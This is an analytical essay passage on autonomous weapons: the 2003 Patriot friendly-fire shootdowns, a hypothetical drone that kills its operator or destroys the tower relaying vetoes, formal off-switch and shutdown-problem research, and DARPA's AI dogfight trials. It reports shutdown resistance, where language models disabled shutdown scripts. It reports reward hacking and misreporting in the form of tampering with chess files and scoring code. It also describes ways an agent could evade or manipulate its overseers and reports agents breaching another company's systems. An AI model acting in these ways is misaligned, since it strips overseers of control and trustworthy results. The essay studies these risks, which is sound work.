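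There were also chances to prevent the F/A-18's loss long before the launch. CNA lists the placement of the Patriots, the failure to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the failure of the E-3 and the Patriot units to build a shared picture of the sky. CNA argues that human control over a weapon should cover all of this planning, because people who focus on the final decision to fire will miss most of the opportunities to prevent such losses.

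### Trusting the screen

The crews were supposed to catch bad classifications. Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. CNA found that in the F/A-18 case, the operator gave the order without examining the information about the track and had not been monitoring the data that identified the jets as friendly.

According to the RAF Board, the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Army's inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley's team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, because it traced their mistakes to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

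Better training might not have been enough. Major General Michael Vane, who asked the laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in at the right moment. With a poorly trained crew, he says, the weapon is in practice fully automatic.

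The crews still had some reason to trust Patriot. It engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable success. A crew that hesitated over a real missile could have lost many soldiers, and Hawley accepts that a mass attack could overwhelm operators who insist on checking every shot. But the crews lacked a way to tell when to trust the system less than usual, and they had little chance to work it out in a minute with poor communications.

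I therefore put most of the fault on the people who wrote and approved the rules, and on the organisation that taught crews not to question them.

 

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) takes a similar view of military AI in general. It treats brittleness (the inability to cope with unusual situations) as a problem for designers, not operators.

Nobody seems to have been formally punished. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order in the F/A-18 shootdown, which Hawley thought unfair and a product of hindsight, but Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot,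 said he did not hold the young men responsible. Some philosophers might call this a responsibility gap, though Hawley's history includes many people who could have acted differently.

### Why "immoral" fits badly

The killing was wrongful in the sense that the Tornado's crew had done nothing to make themselves targets, and nobody who knew who they were would have approved the shot. But the software is better described as amoral than immoral, because it could not recognise a moral reason and so could not act against one. It had a flight profile and a missing radio reply, but nothing that represented two men returning to base.

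The morally important fact was that the aircraft was friendly. The software relied mainly on the IFF reply to establish this, so when the equipment failed, the missing reply counted towards classifying the aircraft as hostile. Arkin's ethical governor has the same weakness.

People make similar mistakes without a classifier. CNA describes two American A-10 pilots who saw something orange on a convoy near Basra in March 2003. They wondered whether it was a panel marking friendly vehicles and asked their controller, who told them there were no friendly forces nearby. They decided the orange objects were rockets, attacked, and killed a British soldier. It makes sense to ask whether those pilots were careless or should have looked again. In the Patriot shootdowns, those questions have to be about the people who wrote the software's criteria or relied on them.

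Patriot's task was to destroy missiles that threatened the battery or the area it defended. The IFF check, the rules of engagement and the crew's power to hold fire were meant to protect friendly aircraft. These safeguards depended on programmers, commanders and crews, and each group could assume that the others had done enough.

### Was it just an equipment failure?

A sceptic could say that the Tornado's IFF equipment broke, as a lorry's brakes might, and that such a failure raises no moral question about the equipment. This is right about the machine, since a faulty power supply is not evidence about whether software can have a conscience. Engineers also made life-and-death choices long before weapons had computers.

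The broken part led to a launch only because somebody had decided that an aircraft which failed to answer and flew in a certain way should count as an incoming missile. Broad criteria let fewer real missiles through, which protects the soldiers around the radar but puts friendly aircrew in more danger. Tighter criteria do the reverse. Choosing the criteria is therefore a moral decision about who should bear the risk of a mistake, even if the people making it think of it as a technical setting.

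The equipment explanation also fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The E-3 had already identified the jet as friendly, but the Patriot system had not connected the available identification with its own track, and the operator had not checked it.

### What changed afterwards

Faulty IFF equipment was only part of the problem. The officer who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, but also for better links between air-defence systems and more control for Patriot operators.

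The most immediate change came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

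The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby, which had failed to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. Trainers began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to show crews how to question the computer's classification.

A later Army manual, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, operators may choose the mode, and according to the manual they typically choose automatic. In 2003, the computer had identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the operators who fired on the F/A-18 believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile. The manual-mode rule for aircraft would therefore not have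 protected either plane, although Weapon Safe might have.

Hawley considered the reforms incomplete. In 2017 he wrote that training was still not much longer and that soldiers still left their posts before they were fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

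## The imagined drone that attacked its operator

Patriot earned no points for its launches, so nothing in its software favoured bypassing the crew. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone whose training did favour bypassing its operator.

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reproduces the Society's summary of the talk. Hamilton said that in a simulated test, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final "go" or "no-go". The drone got points for destroying missiles, but the operator sometimes refused permission. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted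 points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's refusals.

The summary presented all this as fact, and news sites repeated it, including Defence Connect in *Skynet goes rogue*, a headline that refers to the military computer in the *Terminator* films. On 2 June the Society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. An Air Force spokeswoman also denied that any such simulation took place, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023).

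The War Zone pointed out that Air Force headquarters might not know about every small virtual test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. The spokeswoman may therefore not have known about such a test, but that doesn't explain why Hamilton himself withdrew the story. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the test took place and could not determine who first thought of the scenario.

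The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves. Hamilton still stood by the reasoning. He told the Society that the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to in order to realize that this is a plausible ...".

### Ten missile sites

The numbers in this example are invented. A drone is sent against ten missile sites and gets 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator vetoes three of them because families live next door. The drone scores 70 if it obeys and destroys the other seven, but 100 if it first removes the operator's ability to veto and then destroys all ten. The points don't account for the families or the operator, so training that pushes the score upwards favours removing the veto.

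The trainers add a penalty of 50 points for harming the operator. Attacking the operator now scores 100 − 50 = 50, which is worse than obeying. But destroying the tower still scores 100, because it carries no penalty. If the trainers penalise that too, the drone can fly behind a hill where the radio doesn't reach. Engineers call this *specification gaming*, which means that a system scores well on the objective as written while defeating what its authors wanted.

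Even the penalty for harming the operator fails on missions where the operator objects most. Removing the veto gains 10 points for every vetoed site, so a 50-point penalty is enough only if the operator vetoes fewer than five. If the operator vetoes six, obeying scores 40 and attacking the operator scores 50.

The trainers might instead give points only for strikes that the operator has approved. If the operator or the tower is gone at the start of the mission, the drone gets no approvals and scores zero.

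| Course of action | Points for every site | Same, with the 50-point penalty | Points only for approved strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the three vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Attack the operator, then all ten sites | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroy the tower, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Get the operator to approve all ten | 100 | 100 | 100 |

This is an improvement, because the drone no longer gains points by silencing the operator. But it can now score more than 70 only by getting the operator's approvals. If the drone's software also chooses which pictures the operator sees, training would favour pictures that leave out the houses.

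*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that this problem is general. If a capable system treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, any chance that people will override it makes it less likely to achieve that goal. The system can reduce that chance without hurting anyone by influencing the people who hold the veto. In the extreme case, they keep the veto formally but never use it. Clark argues that a goal that includes human welfare would rule out killing the overseers, but not necessarily influencing them in this way. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish the size of the effect, but the last row of the table has the same structure.

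### Blocking the act instead of pricing it

The War Zone asked why the drone would merely lose points for attacking its own side, when the programmers could have made such an attack impossible. Such a constraint would remove the second row of the table, however many sites the operator vetoed, but the third row would remain. A constraint that protects only the operator leaves the tower open to attack, as a penalty does, because somebody has to think of the tower before either can cover it.

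A better constraint would cover what the operator's control depends on. In the simplest version, the weapon cannot launch without a fresh approval for each target, so a drone that destroyed the tower would be unable to fire at anything.

This exposes a gap in Hamilton's story. He said that the human gave the final go or no-go. If the drone had needed a "go" for each strike, it could not have got one after killing its operator. The story makes sense only if the drone could strike unless the operator said no, as Patriot can in automatic mode, or if its software could bypass the check. The War Zone raised the second possibility when it asked whether the system could rewrite its own parameters.

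Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, said in the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* that aircraft control systems always include a second computer as a safeguard, programmed in the old way, which can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. Training the first computer does not change the second one's rules. Arkin's ethical governor would do much the same job as the second computer.

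It may still find a way round them. Carey (2017) analysed this in small mathematical games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a design in which a machine learns what a person values by watching what they do. In these games, the machine has a 10% chance of having a programming error that reverses part of its reward. In half of those cases, the error leads to a loss of 50 for the human. That is 5% of all games, or an average loss of 2.5 per game, while the human can never gain more than 2.

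Carey first gave the human a shutdown button but let the machine decide whether obeying it was worthwhile. The faulty machine calculated that it was not, so the button made no difference. Carey then hard-coded the machine to obey. The human could now shut down the faulty machine and still benefit from the sound one, for an average gain of 0.9. Finally, Carey added a way for the machine to avoid ever reaching the point where the button worked. The faulty machine used it, and the human again lost on average. Attacking the tower in Hamilton's story is an example of this kind of avoidance.

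Another idea is to compensate the drone for being stopped. If it gets 10 points for every vetoed site, obeying scores 70 + 30 = 100, the same as removing the veto. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach *indifference*. Carey found it fragile. If destroying the tower also opens a shorter route, saving fuel worth one point, destroying it scores 101 and training favours it. If the trainers raise the compensation to 12 points to prevent this, the drone scores more for a vetoed site than for a destroyed one, so training favours provoking vetoes.

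In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about this difficulty. They suggest that agents that meet some harmless-looking conditions will often try to stop people from pressing a shutdown button, or to get them to press it, even when doing so sets back the agents' other goals.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and argues against using a single score at all. It proves that no single reward, added up over time, can satisfy all five standard conditions for a *corrigible* system (one that lets people correct it or switch it off) across a broad class of environments. It proposes using separate rewards in strict order of priority instead. The drone would first compare its options by whether the operator could still intervene, and would use points only to break a tie. An option worth 70 points with the radio link intact would therefore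 beat one worth 100, or any higher number, without it.

In practice, this strict ranking is a constraint expressed as rewards. Applied literally, it would make the drone abandon a mission to avoid a tiny extra risk of losing radio contact, so engineers would have to decide how much risk to ignore. They would also have to define "can still intervene", because an operator who sees only flattering pictures can still press the button but may not know there is a reason to.

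### What the drone's software would need

The table assumes that the drone can find the actions that earn the higher scores. A simple missile seeker could not, because its software represents a target and a flight path but not an operator. It therefore could not connect the operator's death with a later launch.

One way a more elaborate drone could come to attack the tower is by planning. It would need a model of the world in which "no-go" messages come from a particular place, travel through the tower and stop if the tower falls. The software would also have to look several steps ahead, because attacking the tower brings no reward by itself and leads to one only when the vetoed sites come into range.

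Or the drone might learn by trial and error, without any such model. If it happens to hit the tower early in training and the mission score is then higher, that action becomes a little more likely. After thousands of missions, hitting the tower could be a habit, even though the software contains nothing that amounts to a reason for doing it.

A drone could learn to attack the tower by trial and error only if the simulator allowed it. Someone would have had to place the tower in the simulated landscape, make it destructible and program the vetoes to stop when it fell. The drone would also have had to be free to aim at objects other than missile sites. If the simulated operator were only a line of code that returned "yes" or "no", the drone could not bomb it. This may be why the experts the BBC consulted were very sceptical of the original story. Some people on social media also suggested that,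 if there had been a test, people had probably planned the scenario in advance.

For the same reason, a drone's good behaviour in simulation is less reassuring. A drone that never attacked a tower in training may have trained in a simulation that had no towers. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies ethics and technology at the research organisation RAND, told Stratton and Kehrt of *The War Horse* that an AI might do "completely unintended things" in a setting it wasn't explicitly trained for. He added that these systems are very difficult to test in all the relevant environments.

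Neither route requires anger or ambition, but the planning version requires a fairly broad understanding of how the world works. That requirement was a good reason to doubt the planning version in 2023 and is a weaker one now.

### Trained models that gamed their tests

Hamilton's drone is imaginary, but researchers have seen real language models exploit the wording of their instructions. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told models to win at chess against a powerful program. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tampered with the file that stored the position so that it showed them winning, instead of outplaying the program.

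METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported similar behaviour on programming tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Some models altered the code that scored them, or found the stored answer that the scoring program used for comparison. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 afterwards whether this was what the user had intended, it answered no. The model could identify the user's intention, so a lack of information does not fully explain the cheating.

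The closest experiment to the tower scenario is another from Palisade, *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025). Models working through simple problems received a notice that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some disabled the shutdown script, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to interfere with it. The models had also been asked to complete the problems, so conflicting instructions may explain part of the result.

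In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test's scorer worked.

All of this evidence comes from language models with access to computers, not from weapons. It shows that capable systems sometimes reach a score by interfering with whatever measures or limits them, and that they can do so without being taught the particular trick. We can't infer from it how often a trained drone would do the same. Clark thinks the incentive is real but regards it as an open question whether today's leading models internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

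### Why a cleverer drone would not be a kinder one

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends his *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This is the standard reply to some readers of Hamilton's story, who will feel that a machine clever enough to think of the tower should also be clever enough to see that killing its operator is wrong.

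"Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. One axis is intelligence, by which Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The other is the final goal, which is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom claims that almost every point on the graph is a possible mind. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Making it more intelligent would improve its counting but wouldn't give it a reason to stop.

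He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, not how hard it would be to build a machine with a given goal.

The best objection comes from moral realists, who think there are objective moral facts. If anyone who fully understands that killing the operator is wrong will be motivated not to do it, then it would seem that a sufficiently intelligent drone must refrain. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still be an excellent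 planner, and Hamilton's drone would need only that skill to attack its operator.

*General purpose intelligence arguing the orthogonality thesis* defends a narrower version in three stages. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, that people who can build a human-level AI could build one with a very wide range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly.

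Bostrom's reply seems good enough for the drone, and it means that an air force cannot count on intelligence as a safeguard. If two drones have the same points table, the better planner is more likely to think of attacking the tower. It doesn't follow that a trained system will probably have a terrible goal. A model that has learned from a great deal of human writing may pick up human concerns, and the thesis doesn't cover how likely that is.

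Bostrom's companion thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and keeping their goals unchanged. He is wary of calling these "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns because failing to do so would get in the way of much else that they want, not because they have a drive to file them. An attack on the tower would likewise be more a means to the drone's goal than an act of rebellion.

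The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the effect is as strong as people assume. According to Clark, Gallow argues that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards keeping its options open, but that we should not think it more likely than not to act to promote its own survival. Clark answers that a goal which takes time to achieve is less likely to succeed if someone shuts the agent down first, whatever the distribution of desires. Clark accepts that this shows only that the agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown, not that it will act on it. For Hamilton's drone, the incentive is the 30 points between obeying and removing the veto, but the drone might not learn in training how to gain them.

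### A drone that is unsure what its operator wants

In all the versions so far, the drone's software treats the points as settled, so a veto is only an obstacle to earning them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that tries to do what a person wants without being sure what that is.

The robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

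Suppose the action is a strike, and the drone's software estimates a 0.6 chance that the strike is worth +40 to the operator and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −60, perhaps because the site may be a decoy in a farmyard. (These numbers are also invented.) Striking at once is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 24 − 24 = 0, and switching off is also worth 0. If the drone waits for an operator who knows which case it is, the operator allows the good strike and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24.

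Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. For a rational human, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0) }

where *U* is the value of the action to the human. The first quantity is the benefit that the robot would give up by switching itself off, here 40 × 0.6 = 24. The second is the harm that it would risk by acting alone, here 60 × 0.4 = 24. Neither can be negative, so with a rational human it never hurts to wait. If the action might be good and might be bad, waiting is strictly better.

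The points-driven drone treats a veto as a loss of 10 points, while the uncertain drone treats it as evidence that the strike was a bad idea. If the points-driven drone is certain that the strike is worth +40, and expects the operator to veto it 40% of the time for reasons unrelated to its value, waiting is again worth 0.6 × 40 = 24, but acting at once is now worth 40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise argue that a robot never has a positive reason to wait if it treats the human as an ordinary part of its surroundings, like the weather.

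The result depends on demanding assumptions, including that the human chooses well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. Suppose the drone's operator makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case. Waiting is then worth 24 − 48*e*, which is 12 if the operator is wrong a quarter of the time and zero if the operator is guessing.

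A drone that is more confident in the strike has less reason to wait for the operator. If its probability that the strike is good rises to 0.9, acting at once is worth 36 − 6 = 30, and waiting is worth 36 − 42*e*. The drone then does better by ignoring the operator if the operator is wrong more than one time in seven. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same danger in a robot that is too certain what an irrational human wants, and so has less reason to let the human switch it off. But a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is no use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that designers should not build such systems on learning methods that fail to account for uncertainty.

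This result is uncomfortable for a weapon. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute to decide, poor communications and a screen that showed false information. A drone that reasoned this way might correctly estimate that its operators often made mistakes, and give their vetoes less weight when they were under the most pressure.

The human may also know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a perfectly helpful machine should then sometimes bypass a perfectly rational human. In their example, an assistant has a piece of code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

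| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on the old system and allow on the new one, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. A drone near the target may detect things that its operator can't see, and the operator may know about a ceasefire that the drone has no record of. Their game assumes that asking has no drawbacks, which is seldom true when a missile crew is about to fire.

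In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the proof's assumptions about the machine. The proof treats the robot as an ideal reasoner that always maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Real machines can only approximate this, and a machine with a special aversion to the worst case might rationally avoid information that could mislead it. The machine may also receive the human's "yes" as a "no". In one example, the machine is 90% sure that the human will like its plan, and acting is worth 40 while deferring is worth 40.5. The difference is so small that a little noise in the signal or a short delay would make acting the better choice.

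Carey's objection is the most serious for engineering. People want an off switch that works when the rest of the design has failed, but this robot defers because of what it believes about human values, so an error in those beliefs can also remove its reason to defer. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a machine of this type is sure to shut down when it should. They include the human never asking for an unnecessary shutdown and the machine knowing everything the human has observed, neither of which anyone could promise in a war.

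Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the game as a simple model of a single decision and acknowledged several of these limits. It still gives designers a reason to avoid making a machine falsely certain of its objective. But an armed drone probably still needs a launch circuit that requires the operator's approval, with the machine's uncertainty as an added safeguard.

### Is "amoral" just another word for a badly written objective?

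An engineer might answer that Hamilton's story is only about a badly designed points system. People told the drone to pursue points for destroying missile sites. Moral considerations entered through the operator's vetoes, which the system treated as lost points. On this view, correcting the points system would correct the drone's behavior, and there would be no more reason to call the drone amoral than to call a thermostat amoral because its owner set it to 40 degrees.

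The engineer is right about the remedy. Calling the drone conscienceless repairs nothing, and it can draw attention away from the people who chose the points. But correcting the drone's objective still leaves it amoral. Suppose it gets points only for approved strikes and obeys all three vetoes. This objective is much better and its operator has no complaint, but nothing in its software concerns the families beside the three sites. It would have spared three empty fields in the same way.

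The difference matters when the drone meets a situation that its objective doesn't cover. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment arises because nobody can specify in advance a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation, just as nobody can write a contract that provides for every event. If they are right, any objective written for a drone will be wrong for some situations.

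Incentives for people have the same defect. If an air force paid its pilots a bonus for each missile site they destroyed, the scheme would be as badly written as the drone's points, and it might well tempt a pilot to exaggerate a threat or argue with the controller. But very few pilots would bomb the controller, because they have reasons not to kill a colleague that have nothing to do with the bonus. Those reasons still apply when the scheme's designer forgets to rule out killing colleagues. The drone has no such reasons unless somebody builds them in, and without them it can reasonably be called "amoral".

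The uncertain drone doesn't fill the gap, because the values it tries to serve, instead of a fixed table, are the operator's. If the operator doesn't care about the families, a strike that kills them can still be worth +40, and the drone will ask permission, receive it and fire.

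## Learned pilots in simulated dogfights

Hamilton's drone was imaginary, but engineers have trained software to fight for points in a simulator. In 2019 and 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams built software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. Host's *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* lists the entrants, which ranged from the aerospace giant Lockheed Martin to Heron Systems, a small company.

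Each match was a dogfight, a one-on-one fight at close range, and the only weapon was the gun. After rounds in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams met for the finals in August 2020. Heron's agent, Falco, won the tournament and then beat an F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, 5–0. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, which lost to Falco in the final, also beat an Air Force weapons instructor 5–0.

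The Falco software had an important advantage because it always had perfect information about both aircraft, as Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* points out, and no real sensor provides that. But Banger did not have to endure the g-forces of hard turns.

### Points for pointing the gun

The simulator replaced bullets with a narrow cone extending from each aircraft's nose. While an opponent is inside the cone and between 500 and 3,000 feet away, it loses "health" every second at the rate

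damage = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

where *d* is the distance in feet. The rate is 0.4 at 2,000 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet, so it pays to get close. Inside 500 feet the gun does nothing. An aircraft loses when its health reaches zero, either from gunfire or because it flew below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stands in for the ground. If neither has lost after 300 seconds, the match is a draw. In Pope and colleagues' description of these rules, collisions cause no damage.

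An untrained agent almost never points its nose at the opponent, so it would almost never score and would have nothing to learn from. Lockheed Martin's team therefore used *reward shaping*, giving extra points for steps towards the goal. PHANG-MAN could earn points for getting behind the opponent and pointing at it, for closing in from behind, and for holding it in the cone. It could lose points when the opponent did the same, when it flew too low, and when it came too close while chasing from behind. The team added the last penalty to stop the agent from overshooting.

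PHANG-MAN combines three separately trained *policies* (learned ways of choosing an action in each situation) with a selector that switches between them ten times a second. The team trained one policy with all the rewards above. It trained the other two, called "shooters", without the bonus for being behind the opponent or the penalty for coming too close, and they learned to attack from every side, including head on. The "aggressive" shooter's reward for a hit was about twice as large at 1,000 feet as at 2,900 feet, while the "conservative" shooter's reward was the same across that range.

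Training began with easy scripted opponents and moved on to harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the results, and the team kept adjusting the rewards. Heron trained Falco for about five weeks, on at least four billion examples, against a league of 102 other agents whose rewards varied.

### The head-on pass

Falco usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Falco against other programs. DARPA's commentators called it "hyperaggressive", and *Round One* explained that the system "isn't constrained by self-preservation instincts".

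The contest's scoring explains Falco's behaviour better than a general lack of self-preservation does, because Falco did learn to avoid the ground. Hitting the hard deck, the minimum altitude, lost the match, while a near miss with another aircraft carried no penalty. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, so the team made avoiding it the priority for the finals. In the fifth fight, Banger took the combat down to the hard deck, perhaps hoping that Falco would crash, but it didn't. Heron's training rewards may not have matched the contest's scoring exactly.

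PHANG-MAN looked more prudent than Falco. In the final, it tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking. In most rounds PHANG-MAN did not survive the first exchange, and Falco finished with only a little health left. Pope and colleagues suspect that PHANG-MAN's caution was a side effect of its training. They had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten to give the agents more gunnery practice in each fight, so a single exchange seldom decided the fight and good positioning mattered more. They also hadn't given PHANG-MAN any information about its opponent's remaining health, so it would let a nearly beaten opponent go.

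The team later suggested that PHANG-MAN could make a trustworthy wingman where "self-preservation is paramount". The difference between the two agents may largely result from a health setting that someone chose for convenience, though a spectator might well have called one agent reckless and the other careful.

### Did the human show more restraint?

Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out nearly head-on attacks. These rules prevent accidents. The Center for Public Integrity adds that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris, which is a reason to keep a distance in combat too.

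The simulator enforced neither limit. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely". If so, Banger lacked restraint too. He knew the rules but broke them, presumably because a collision in virtual reality hurts nobody.

Separation is a poor measure of which pilot was more aggressive, because Falco and Banger are equally close to each other whoever closed the distance. The gun-angle rule would be a better test, since only the aircraft taking the shot can break it, but the Center for Public Integrity reports that Banger lost all five fights without firing once. Javorsek's remark therefore doesn't establish that the two were equally aggressive.

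Banger himself thought there was a difference, because following the training rules builds habits. He said he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something or taking a head-on shot, and that the AI would exploit this. His restraint apparently persisted to some extent in a simulator that didn't reward it, while Falco had no earlier career that could have given it such habits.

But it isn't clear that the habit was a moral one. A pilot who stays 500 feet from a colleague in peacetime is protecting the colleague's life as well as his own. The training limits would not apply in real air combat, and Banger said that against a single enemy he "would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". Attacking an enemy head on may be brave or foolish, but it doesn't wrong anyone in the way that shelling a hospital does. Arkin even thought it a moral advantage that a robot doesn't need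 to protect itself, because it could risk holding its fire. In Falco's case, having no need to protect itself made its attacks more aggressive. Whether this leads to patience or recklessness depends on what else the designers reward.

### What a collision costs

An invented example shows how a scoring scheme can favour the head-on pass. The agent gets +1000 for a win, −1000 for a loss and 0 for anything else, including a collision that destroys both aircraft. A head-on pass wins 50% of the time, loses 20% and ends in a collision 30%, so its expected score is 0.5 × 1000 − 0.2 × 1000 + 0.3 × 0 = 300. A cautious approach wins 40% of the time, loses 20% and never ends in a collision, so its expected score is 200. Training therefore favours the head-on pass, even though it destroys the agent's own aircraft in 50% of fights, compared with 20% for the cautious approach.

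| Manoeuvre | Win | Loss | Collision | Draw | Score if a collision is 0 | Score if a collision is −1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on pass | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Wider pass | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 250 | 230 |
| Cautious approach | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 200 | 200 |

If the designers set the penalty for a collision at −1000, the head-on pass's score drops to zero. Any penalty harsher than about −333 makes it score lower than the cautious approach. But the pilot might then learn the wider pass, which scores higher than the cautious approach and still ends in a collision in two fights out of a hundred. As with the penalties on Hamilton's drone, the penalty makes collisions rarer but doesn't rule them out.

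Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, use the same values of +1000, −1000 and 0 for the outcome of a fight. They multiply the outcome by 0.3 and add small terms that reward pointing at the enemy and penalise having a missile close behind. Their reward has no term for collisions, but this probably matters less than in a dogfight because their aircraft fight with missiles from beyond visual range.

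Other designers have explicitly considered ramming. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), the agent earns its success reward only if a missile hits the opponent, and gets nothing for bringing it down by ramming. This removes the incentive to ram, but doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to avoid a collision, since a collision also earned nothing in the invented scheme.

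*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) gives its "fight" policy between +1 and +2 for destroying an enemy, −2 for being destroyed, −2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and −5 for leaving the map. The penalty for leaving the map is two and a half times the penalty for destroying a friendly aircraft, for a practical rather than a moral reason. Aircraft might leave the map less often, so each case had to count for more if the agent was to learn from it. A separate "commander" policy decides when each aircraft should fight or escape. Its reward omits the penalty for friendly kills, although the policies it directs were trained with that penalty.

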